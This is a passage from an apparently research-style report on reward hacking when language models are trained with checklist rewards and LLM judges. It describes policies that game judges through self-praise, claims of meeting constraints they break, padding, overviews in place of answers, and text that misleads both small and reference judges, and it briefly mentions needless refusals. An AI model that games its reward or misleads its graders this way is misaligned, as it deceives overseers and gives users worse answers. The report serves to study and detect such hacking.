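In these experiments, the strong judge removed most wrong credits, stopped their share from growing and prevented the decline on HealthBench. Some errors remained, and a better judge could not fix the checklists themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even accurate judging could favor worse responses.

Strong judges also have trouble with difficult items. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 items from instruction-following benchmarks. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on items the response meets and its accuracy on items the response does not meet, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.6% on the easy items and 75.9% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, a common judge, scored 84.4% on the easy items and 56.0% on the hard ones.

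How the judge grades the list may also matter. In Pan and colleagues' tests, balanced accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points when the judge graded one item at a time instead of the whole list, and by 7 to 9 points when it reasoned before giving a verdict. But their benchmark keeps only items on which judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, which probably makes whole-list grading look worse than it is. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical items one at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

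More accurate judges do not always train better policies. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies with 12 different judges and measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models by F1 score (maximum 1). Some results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench questions are below. The policy scored 0.16 before training.

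| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Of two judges with the same agreement score, one produced a policy that tied for best in the table and the other produced the worst. Plesner and colleagues point out that GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, which F1 does not measure. Their results are good evidence that a cheap judge can be enough, but weaker evidence that judge error is harmless. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and their HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps. The decline under GPT-4o-mini, with a similar number of prompts per step, began only after step 200.

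A judge that works well in one setup can also fail in another. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with judges that read the whole checklist and gave a single rating. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, 97% of the trained policy's responses reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. The HealthBench score under that limit fell from 0.266 to 0.208. Truncation probably caused part of the drop, but the training had plainly favored length.

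They had more success with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, below the 0.338 with DeepSeek alone, but also excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. A few over-credited responses can receive very large advantages, as in the group of 16 above, so it makes sense that removing them would help. But this method cannot catch errors that both judges make, and the similar mix of errors under GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B suggests that shared errors may be common.

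Shared errors also threaten the reference judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B and then used them to train policies. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies ended up scoring high with them while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using larger judges only delayed this, and giving the judge a checklist for each instruction did not prevent it.

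Policies trained with small judges that had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B scored well with both the small judge and the large one. The researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to write text that misled both judges. If responses misled a panel of reference judges in the same way, the exploitation rate would not include them.

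## Self-praise and other text aimed at the judge

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) show a response from a policy they trained with a checklist reward. A teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, with fruit or vegetables in about half of them. The model writes five jokes and adds a bracketed note after each one about the requirements it meets. It then says that about half the jokes involve fruit or vegetables, although four of the five do, and prints the set three more times. The notes are no use to the teacher, who can read the jokes, but a judge working through a list of requirements may take them as evidence that the response meets those requirements.

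Text is *aimed at the judge* when it changes the score without changing the answer. One test is to delete the text and score the response again. If the score falls but the user has lost nothing, the text was aimed at the judge.

With self-praise, a response earns credit for how it describes itself, whereas most of the errors in the previous section came from text about the subject, such as advice that nearly met an item. Self-praise usually widens both of the gaps defined earlier. The judge credits items that the response does not meet, so R rises above R*. The extra text also makes the response worse, so Q falls, while R* stays the same if no item covers commentary.

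A more accurate judge closes the first gap. Self-praise then neither raises nor lowers the reward, so training does not discourage the habit in a policy that already has it. A general criterion against self-praise adds the missing penalty.

### Comments that belong in the answer

A response can comment on itself for good reasons. If a user asks for a 100-word summary with a word count at the end, the count is part of the answer. If the model is unsure about a dose, the user needs to know. In separate experiments, *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used honesty principles, which require the model to express uncertainty and admit errors, and a principle against self-praise, which requires it to avoid commenting on its own response. A developer who applied both literally would reward an admission of uncertainty under the honesty principles and penalize it under the principle against self-praise.

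A better criterion would be whether the comment gives the user something to act on. For example, "I am not certain of this date" gives the user a reason to check the date. The model can write "This answer is accurate and complete" about any answer, and it gives the user nothing to act on.

Self-checks can also be false. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a party invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The policy wrote an invitation with 14, followed by a statement that it had used five. It then rewrote the invitation several times, adding more remarks about the limit. Even a correct count would not have belonged in the response, because the user wanted text to send to other parents.

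### A sentence that reverses a reward model

Sun and colleagues encountered self-praise two years before checklists became common in training. Their reward model scores a response by a few written principles included in its input, which this report calls general criteria. To teach the model to obey prohibitions, they inverted some principles in its training data. Under the inverted concision principle, for example, the model should prefer responses that avoid addressing the task directly.

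In preliminary runs, the policy frequently praised its own answers and picked up two other habits, which concerned the content of its responses. Sun and colleagues wrote an extra principle against each habit. They describe these principles as markedly effective in training but do not report how often the policy praised itself before and after they were added.

They did measure the effect on the reward model. They took pairs of responses from a helpfulness test set, in which people had marked the better response, and added a passage that begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and then calls the response helpful, accurate and detailed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better response higher, where guessing would give 50%.

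| Principles that the reward model received | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with added self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| None (a standard reward model) | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Harmlessness | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| Against habits seen in training, such as commenting on one's own response | 69.8 | 89.8 |

Sun and colleagues do not state which response in each pair received the self-praise, but the scores make sense only if it was the rejected one. If both responses had received it, neither would have gained an advantage, so accuracy should not have fallen far below 50%. Adding it only to the better response would have raised accuracy for any model that rewards self-praise. With the helpfulness principles, accuracy fell by 55 percentage points, so the added text must have changed the model's judgment from right to wrong on at least 55% of the pairs.

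The model reached 89.8% accuracy on pairs in which only the worse response contained self-praise, 20 points above its accuracy on ordinary pairs. A model that penalizes self-praise gets most of these pairs right without weighing anything else, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model became better at comparing answers. If the self-praise had been in the better response, the same penalty would presumably have lowered accuracy.

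The result is still good evidence that a written criterion can reverse a preference for self-praise. An oversized penalty may not matter much in training, since the policy can avoid it by leaving the praise out. The oversized penalty would matter if it also applied to honest statements of doubt, which the test does not include.

On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell only slightly on helpfulness, from 72.1% to 69.8%, and rose from 64.1% to 66.9% on a similar test of harmlessness. Sun and colleagues mention more than one new principle but quote only the one on commenting, so the others may account for some of the change.

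The standard reward model, which received no principles, was much harder to mislead than the one with helpfulness principles. This may be partly because the added text calls the response natural, accurate and specific, words that also appear in the principles Sun and colleagues used to train their model. A model that has learned to look for named qualities may be easier to mislead by naming them. This is only a guess, because the two models also had different training data, but if correct, it would be a concern for checklists, which consist of named requirements.

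### Self-praise under a checklist reward

Yun He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick with a checklist for each instruction. In early experiments, the model began to write phrases such as "all instructions are followed" in its responses. A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge passed every item and 0 otherwise, so if only one item would fail, persuading the judge to pass it raised the reward from 0 to 1.

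The judge's prompt may also have encouraged this phrase. Under that prompt, the judge has to give a verdict on each item and then an overall yes or no on whether the response satisfies all requirements, and a response that contains "all instructions are followed" already supplies the overall answer.

The first remedy, from He and colleagues, was a better judge. Human experts gave a verdict and a reason for each checklist item in a response. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of items on which the judge agreed with the experts. On responses held back from training, agreement with the experts, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

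These figures measure agreement on responses in general, not specifically on responses that praise themselves. He and colleagues assessed resistance to gaming by reading responses, and the example they print is the dragon invitation. The policy trained with the original judge wrote the version with 14 exclamation points. With the trained judge, the policy wrote a single invitation with no remarks on the limit. That invitation still breaks the limit, with nine exclamation points, but it does not claim to meet it.

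The second remedy added two general criteria to every checklist. The first is that the response is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second is that the response is complete, so that its last sentence is not cut off. Completeness is relevant here because policies that add a lot of commentary also tend to reach the length limit.

He and colleagues write that the criteria fully address the problem in their experiments, but they tested this only qualitatively, by training again without the criteria and comparing responses. The jokes with bracketed notes come from the run without the criteria. With the criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. That response is cleaner, but all five jokes involve fruit or vegetables, so it is no closer to the half that the teacher wanted. He and colleagues do not report how often self-praise appeared in either run,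 or how the policy scored on benchmarks without the criteria. The full method raised the average score on their own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain comes from the trained judge, the criteria and the checklists together.

The two remedies are linked because the judge also applies the general criteria. A criterion against self-praise would be of limited use if self-praise can sway the judge. The default setup included both general criteria. If He and colleagues kept them in the run with the original judge, that judge accepted several rewritten invitations as a clean response despite the criteria.

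### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from self-praise. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the setup with planted errors described earlier, to separate that part of the score from the rest. One judge gives each response a *clean score* against its checklist. A second judge, the same model with a different prompt, looks only for the planted feature, and the response earns the bonus of 0.5 if it is present.

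Wang and colleagues planted a preference for self-praise in some runs. In others, they rewarded a rigid three-part layout, a tone of blessing or reassurance, or certain wording, such as "empower" or the closing phrase "feel free". They trained on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the bonus was common and the feature was widespread among top-scoring responses. With a typical threshold, about a fifth of all responses had to earn the bonus. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent answer. These are the six runs in which hacking appeared:

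| Training data | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares good and poor responses from the first 60 steps, where a good response is one with a clean score above 0.5:

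odds ratio = (odds that a good response has the feature) / (odds that a poor response has it)

Suppose that 5% of good responses and 9% of poor ones praise themselves. The odds of self-praise are then 0.05/0.95 for good responses and 0.09/0.91 for poor ones, a ratio of 0.53. When this ratio is near 1, updates that favor good responses also preserve self-praise. When it is well below 1, those updates discourage self-praise, and the policy takes longer to learn that it raises the reward.

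Within each dataset, a lower ratio always goes with a later onset. The pattern is looser across datasets, where the highest ratio in the table goes with only the third-earliest onset. Small differences in the ratio are also unreliable, since the ratio for layout was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The main pattern probably does not depend on such small differences, because the ratios for self-praise are far below the others.

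The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the feature occurs. Under GRPO, a feature that appears in none of the sampled responses cannot receive an advantage, whatever its ratio. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain why two runs showed no hacking, one that rewarded tone on VerInstruct and one that rewarded layout on HealthBench. They expect the policy would find these bonuses with much longer training, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a training run without hacking does not show that the judge has no exploitable preferences.

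A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. On HealthBench, hacking with words began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. Bonus size had almost no effect on how fast the layout then spread. At every size, its smoothed frequency took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. The policy's ability to produce the layout seems to limit how fast it spreads. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for the layout, it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 95% for self-praise.

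### What the self-praise cost

Self-praise lowered benchmark scores more than any other planted preference. After training on VerInstruct, Wang and colleagues tested the policy on IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. The policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Training with the self-praise bonus therefore left the policy worse than before on both benchmarks. The other preferences also left IFBench scores below the starting point, at 27.3, but HealthBench scores slightly above it.

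Some of the drop on IFBench could come directly from the added text, since an extra closing sentence can break a constraint on length or on how the response ends. That is less likely on HealthBench, where physicians' criteria mainly concern the content of the advice, so the answers themselves probably got worse there. Deleting the praise from one response leaves the rest of the answer intact, but over hundreds of training steps the bonus for praise reduces the clean score's influence on the updates.

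A benchmark scored by a judge model may not show the damage from rewarding self-praise. Among the policies trained on VerInstruct, the one with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the one without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to the same patterns that the bonus rewarded. The policies trained on HealthBench do not support this explanation, since the bonus lowered their Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5.

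### How far a planted preference resembles a natural one

Self-praise appeared without a planted bonus in training by Sun and colleagues and by He and colleagues, so the behavior in CHERRL is realistic, but the incentive behind it is less realistic. The clean score has a maximum of 1, and a flawless answer with self-praise scores 1.5, so adding self-praise raises the score however good the answer is. With an ordinary judge, self-praise can only raise the score by getting credit for items that the response fails, and a flawless answer fails none. The natural incentive should therefore shrink as the policy improves, while the planted one stays the same.

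The planted bonus is also unusually dependable. The second judge checks only for the feature, and the bonus is worth half of a perfect clean score. An ordinary judge will accept some boasts and ignore others, depending on the wording and the item. Both differences suggest that CHERRL overstates how thoroughly self-praise takes over and how much harm it does. But policies often meet only a minority of their items, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, so they can still have plenty of credit to gain by persuading an ordinary judge.

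A judge's natural preferences may be worse than planted ones in one respect, because they come in combinations. A boast also makes a response longer and more confident in tone, so a judge that favors self-praise, length and confidence would reward it for all three. Wang and colleagues planted one preference at a time and leave combinations to future work.

The strength of the natural preference probably depends on the judge. It reversed most comparisons in Sun and colleagues' test, but they used a reward model from 2023. The clean judge in CHERRL, Qwen3.5-27B, is more recent, and training with it alone improved the policy on both IFBench and HealthBench. Wang and colleagues do not report how much self-praise appeared in those runs. Their clean score may still have natural biases, since "clean" means only that they added no bonus to it. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training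 steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The planted setup is therefore better for comparing preferences or testing detectors than for estimating how common or harmful self-praise is in practice.

### Finding self-praise in a training log

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test a detector, a language model that reads training logs and has tools for sampling responses and running code. It sees each response with its step, instruction, checklist and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus, so it has the same information as a developer with an ordinary judge. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected pattern occurs at different steps, and narrows down when the increase began.

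The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. For the two runs with self-praise, it was off by only four and six steps. It cost about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also detected every case, but were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps without comparing them over time, missed three of the six runs, and giving it the scores did not help.

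Every run in this test contained hacking, so the results don't measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues left out the two runs without hacking, which would have been a natural check. The planted features are also easy to spot in the text, and subtler persuasion might not contain a phrase to count.

The detector can also give the wrong reason for a change even when its timing is nearly right. Another version placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step early, but attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who responded by adding a criterion against templates would not have removed the self-praise.

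## Responses that satisfy the checklist and serve the reader badly

A poor answer can earn full marks if the checklist is incomplete, even when the judge is accurate and the response contains no self-praise.

Suppose a user who can run 5 kilometers asks for a two-week running plan. The checklist has five items of equal weight:

1. Does the text cover both weeks?
2. Does it include rest days?
3. Does it include runs of different lengths?
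4. Does the distance increase gradually?
5. Does it include advice on avoiding injury?

The policy writes: "A good two-week plan has three runs a week, with a rest day after each. Two runs should be short and one longer. Keep the distances comfortable in the first week and add about a tenth in the second. Warm up before each run, and stop if anything hurts."

This response passes all five items, and a stricter judge would have no grounds to fail any of them. But the user wanted a plan they could follow, and the response only describes one in general terms, leaving out which days to run and how far.

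A real plan, with a distance for each running day, would also score 1 if it met all five items, and then GRPO would favor neither response. GRPO can still favor overviews, because they are easier to get right. A policy that has to fill in 14 days may omit the injury advice. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains eight overviews that score 1 and eight plans, four of which also score 1 while the other four omit the injury advice and score 0.8. The responses that score 1 receive an advantage of +0.58 and the other four receive −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for overviews and −0.58 for plans, so the update makes overviews more likely.

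### Overviews and needless teaching

Besides self-praise, Sun and colleagues saw two such habits in 2023. The policy often gave high-level advice instead of a concrete solution. It also taught too much, for example by adding similar problems after solving the one in the question. Their reward came from general principles, so high-level advice is not a problem only with checklists. Such advice can satisfy general criteria too if none of them requires the response to do the task. Their training also used a bonus for length, which may have encouraged the extra teaching.

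Viswanathan and colleagues saw overviews in early RLCF runs, though they give no example or count. These overviews are the same habit under a checklist reward. One kind of checklist can allow both an overview, which contains too little, and an over-explained answer, because an item about content passes as soon as the content appears, however thin it is and whatever surrounds it.

In more recent runs, the problem has mostly been that responses include too much. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with medical checklists from RubricHub. They print the trained model's answer to a user who asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model answers both questions and signs off with "Stay well!" It then adds a note about emergencies, signs off again, and starts over under the heading "Detailed Information". The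 printed text breaks off partway through another list of drugs, by which point the model has recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times.

Extra explanation can also introduce errors. In another example from Ryu and colleagues, the user asks how much work a force does on a particle that moves once around a circle. The policy correctly computes 2π, then adds a step to verify the result. In that step it wrongly calls the force field conservative, which would make the work zero. It keeps the correct answer, but a student who reads the whole response has to resolve the contradiction.

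### The same judges with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether better checklist scores meant better responses. They took the model trained with their strong medical judge, which made relatively few errors, and had the three reference judges compare its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on eight.

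The judges without a checklist also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell the most, but the drop in correctness may matter more to a patient. On the judges' scale, a score of 5 means one or two minor errors, and a score of 3 means three or four incorrect claims.

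The overall rating fell in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, but it fell less when the training judge was stronger. On ratings that seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone, the drop in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it was 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge reduced the drop by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. An incomplete checklist could explain some or all of the remaining drop.

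### What the judges' own preferences do to the result

Language models that compare responses often favor longer ones. The trained model lost the comparison even though its responses were almost three times as long as the untrained model's. If a preference for length were the only bias, the result would understate how much worse the trained responses were.

However, the judges' instructions worked against their usual preference for length. Even the comparison "without a checklist" used the five qualities in the table as criteria, and two of them, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. The prompt also required judges to score a response with many items and several errors below "a shorter response that is fully accurate". Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared a checklist with a set of general criteria, some of which favor the untrained model's style. Their results don't show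 whether the instructions outweighed the judges' preference for length.

The choice of evaluation prompt can decide such a comparison. Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt to compare two policies trained with modified rewards against the untrained model. The policies wrote about 6,700 characters per response, while the untrained model wrote 2,400. They won 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons under this prompt, but 88.6% and 65.2% under a different published prompt. The policy trained with the ordinary checklist reward won only 3.1% under the original prompt. Ryu and colleagues left it out of the second test because of this result, so its win rate under the other prompt is unknown.

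Judges can also disagree when they have the same instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B with checklists in four domains. Two judges compared responses from before and after training, and were told to consider usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and needless length. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

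| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The judges reached opposite conclusions in science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model, but it failed nearly all of the responses it had preferred when it assessed redundancy separately. It apparently gave completeness more weight than brevity, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Either preference could be right, depending on the reader. Someone surveying a research field may want every method listed, while a parent with a sick child needs to know whether to go to the hospital.

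The evidence against the trained model is strongest in medicine, where all five judges in the two papers preferred the untrained model. But both judges strongly preferred the trained model on writing tasks, so training on a checklist does not always make responses worse.

Physician-written criteria from HealthBench, which were not used in training, provide a check that does not rely on overall preference. One example is whether the response recommends emergency care clearly enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the medical policy's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's checklists for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the physicians' criteria also fell with two other judges, though by different amounts, from 33.7 to 14.4 and from 78.0 to 69.8.

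One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that the response not bury the advice to seek emergency care in so much text that it distracts the user. The other requires the response either to ask for the details that determine how urgent the situation is or to give advice for each likely situation.

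Language models applied these criteria, which still penalize some kinds of length. None of the comparisons measured whether patients or other users preferred the shorter responses.

### Presence items and absence items

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the checklist items reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 checklists. Presence items, which reward a response for containing something, had 90.2% of the total weight, and absence items had 8.6%. The table shows how much of each kind the policy satisfied before and after training.

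| What the item covers | Share of weight | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
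| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

With these weights, the gain on presence items adds about 13.4 points to the reward and the loss on absence items subtracts about 0.2, so the reward barely penalizes the policy for doing slightly worse on absence items.

Among checklist items about content, the gains were largest for content that is easiest to add. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question, so the policy can learn to include it everywhere. A specific statement is harder to add because the policy must have learned the fact.

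All five items for the running plan are presence items, probably because a model can work out from the request that a plan needs rest days and increasing distances. Predicting how a response will go wrong is much harder, especially since training changes what the policy writes. The response might repeat itself, digress into choosing shoes, invent a statistic, or give an overview instead of a plan. A separate item for each possible fault would make the list endless.

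A broad item such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers many faults at once, but the judge has to check every claim in the response. An item that requires the response to include something needs only one suitable passage. Extra text therefore gives a response more chances to pass items that require something, but also more chances to fail items that prohibit something.

### Longer responses and more false claims

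During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Hard prompts tend to produce low scores and more errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training. Responses that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Satisfying absence items did not correlate with length.

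Satisfaction of presence items also had almost no correlation with the *share* of claims that were false (−0.01). The policy made more claims as it covered more items, and some of them were false, but its individual claims do not seem to have become less reliable.

Covering more checklist items takes some extra text. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), edits that made GPT-5.6-Terra's HealthBench answers meet one more criterion added about 30 words on average, and edits that made them fail one shortened them. The medical checklists in Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis have about 26 items each, and training raised total satisfaction by 13.5 points, or roughly three or four items. At 30 words per item, the added items should take around 700 characters, but the responses grew by almost 3,700.

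This comparison is rough because the models and checklists differ, but the gap has a plausible explanation. The policy's input during training doesn't include the checklist, so the policy can't tailor its response to the items. Adding a paragraph raises the reward if it happens to match an item and usually doesn't lower it otherwise, so training favors responses that include anything that might be on the list.

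On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, perhaps because its responses grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced checklists, which give absence items 22.5% of the weight. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's lists and the judges rated responses without a checklist.

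### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Training changes coverage, length and accuracy together, so the figures can't establish that the balance of items caused the decline. The team suggests testing this by changing the weights.

Ryu and colleagues later did this. Their ordinary run closely matched the earlier one, with satisfaction of presence items rising by 15.0 points and satisfaction of absence items falling by 3.2. They then had a language model increase the weights of the absence items and trained again. The new policy's responses were almost as long, at 9,106 characters compared with 9,195. Its win rate against the untrained model rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on RubricHub prompts but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench.

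The result suggests that the main problem is that important items are missing, rather than that the existing absence items have too little weight. Raising an item's weight helps only if the item covers the fault. For example, one absence item in RubricHub requires that the response not fabricate eligibility criteria. Giving that item more weight will not stop a policy from recommending cetirizine four times.

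Editing responses and scoring them again also tests the reward, and requires no training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The score changes below are in points on a scale of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no item requires | +22.7 |
| Name something on the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
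| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording changes the score by about a point, so the last two effects are too small to distinguish from noise. Adding material raised the reward sharply, while removing the most important advice barely changed it. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because each edit changes one thing. But it does not isolate the effect of the incomplete checklist, since the training judge did the scoring and may have made errors. If no checklist item required the added material, it should have earned credit only by chance or through such errors, and 22.7 points are hard to explain by chance.

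The paper attributes the damage mainly to the formula that adds up the item scores. Under a weighted average, a policy that misses the crucial item can make up for it by passing several easy ones. When the researchers kept the wording of the items but gave credit only for groups in which every item passed, the score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9, up from 26.0. That recovers about a third of the fall from 54.1, so the formula caused some of the damage. Items missing from the checklist could still account for the rest.

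Halving the maximum response length during training made responses 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shorter responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not rule out harm from length. It shows that a policy can write much less and still leave out or bury the advice that matters.

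## Directness, detail and tone as criteria for every response

A model writing a checklist for a running plan can predict that the plan needs rest days, but it can hardly predict that the response will sign off twice or digress into advice on shoes. Many such faults are problems with directness, amount of detail or tone, which matter for almost any request.

Viswanathan and colleagues added a universal requirement to every checklist. Under this requirement, a response must "directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information" and should "match the context and the instruction, whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". This explicitly covers directness and tone, but sets only an upper limit on detail.

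### Directness

A response is *direct* when it does what the user asked, instead of describing how to do it or commenting on the request. Directness is different from brevity and relevance. A full translation of a 40-page lease is direct, despite its length, if the user asked for one. "That depends on several factors" is indirect even though it is short, and so is a response that stays on the subject but never does the task.

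A response can be relevant to a request without answering it directly, as examples from Sun and colleagues show. They sampled 64 responses to each request from one model, then used their reward model to pick the best one under different sets of principles. One of the helpfulness principles was to keep the response "straightforward and on-point". In one example, a user asked how the model would introduce itself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet. With the helpfulness principles, the reward model picked a speech beginning "Hail, my lords and ladies!" With the honesty principles, it picked a description of bowing to the monarch, stating a name and title, and expressing gratitude. When the request was to review a symphony concert, the helpfulness principles led to a review, while the honesty principles led to seven steps for writing one, starting with attending the concert.

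The outline makes some sense under the honesty principles. To review a concert it never attended, the model would have to invent facts, which it can avoid by writing a plan for the review instead. A general criterion can therefore encourage overviews if an outline satisfies it more easily than the finished work does. Sun and colleagues hand-picked these questions, so the examples can't show how often this happens.

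Viswanathan and colleagues added their requirement because of overviews, but most of its wording on directness targets excess content instead. An overview is on topic and has nothing to cut, so a judge can fail it only for not addressing the request directly. The vague running plan in the previous section might well pass, since a judge could reasonably see a general plan as a direct answer to a request for a plan. A criterion aimed at overviews would require the response to contain the finished thing that the user wanted.

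Directness is harder to judge when a question has a false premise. Suppose a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when the prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. A reply that explains the importance of relativity looks direct, and a judge that applies the directness requirement narrowly might treat a correction as off-topic. But a proper answer has to include the correction, so a careful judge should accept it, especially if it comes in the first sentence.

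The checklist may still reward the wrong reply. Suppose its only item is whether the text explains why the committee honored relativity, and this item has the same weight as the universal requirement. A response that accepts the premise passes both and scores 1, while one that corrects the premise fails the item and scores 0.5. Sun and colleagues had a principle, Candor, that a model should explain why a question makes no sense or is not factually coherent instead of giving an incorrect answer. Adding Candor with the same weight would give both responses 2/3, so training would favor neither. For training to favor the correction, someone would also have to remove the faulty item.

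Candor is worded to apply to every request, but Sun and colleagues used it for only some prompts. For each prompt, they drew three principles at random from a list of 14. If each principle was equally likely to be drawn, Candor was used for about 21% of prompts. For about 60%, the reward model received neither Candor nor the principle on honesty and accuracy.

A needless refusal is even less direct than an overview. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce such refusals by training Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model that sometimes refused harmless requests, using only helpfulness principles. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, rose slightly from 6.88 to 6.95. They do not report whether the model refused less often.

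### Detail

A response has *fitting detail* when it gives the user enough to act on or understand and leaves out anything they have no use for. A response can be both vague and excessive if it covers too many points without being specific about any of them. The table shows four invented answers to a user who asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk.

| Answer | Too vague? | Too much? |
|---|---|---|
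| "It depends on the egg and on your taste." | Yes | No |
| "About six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." | No | No |
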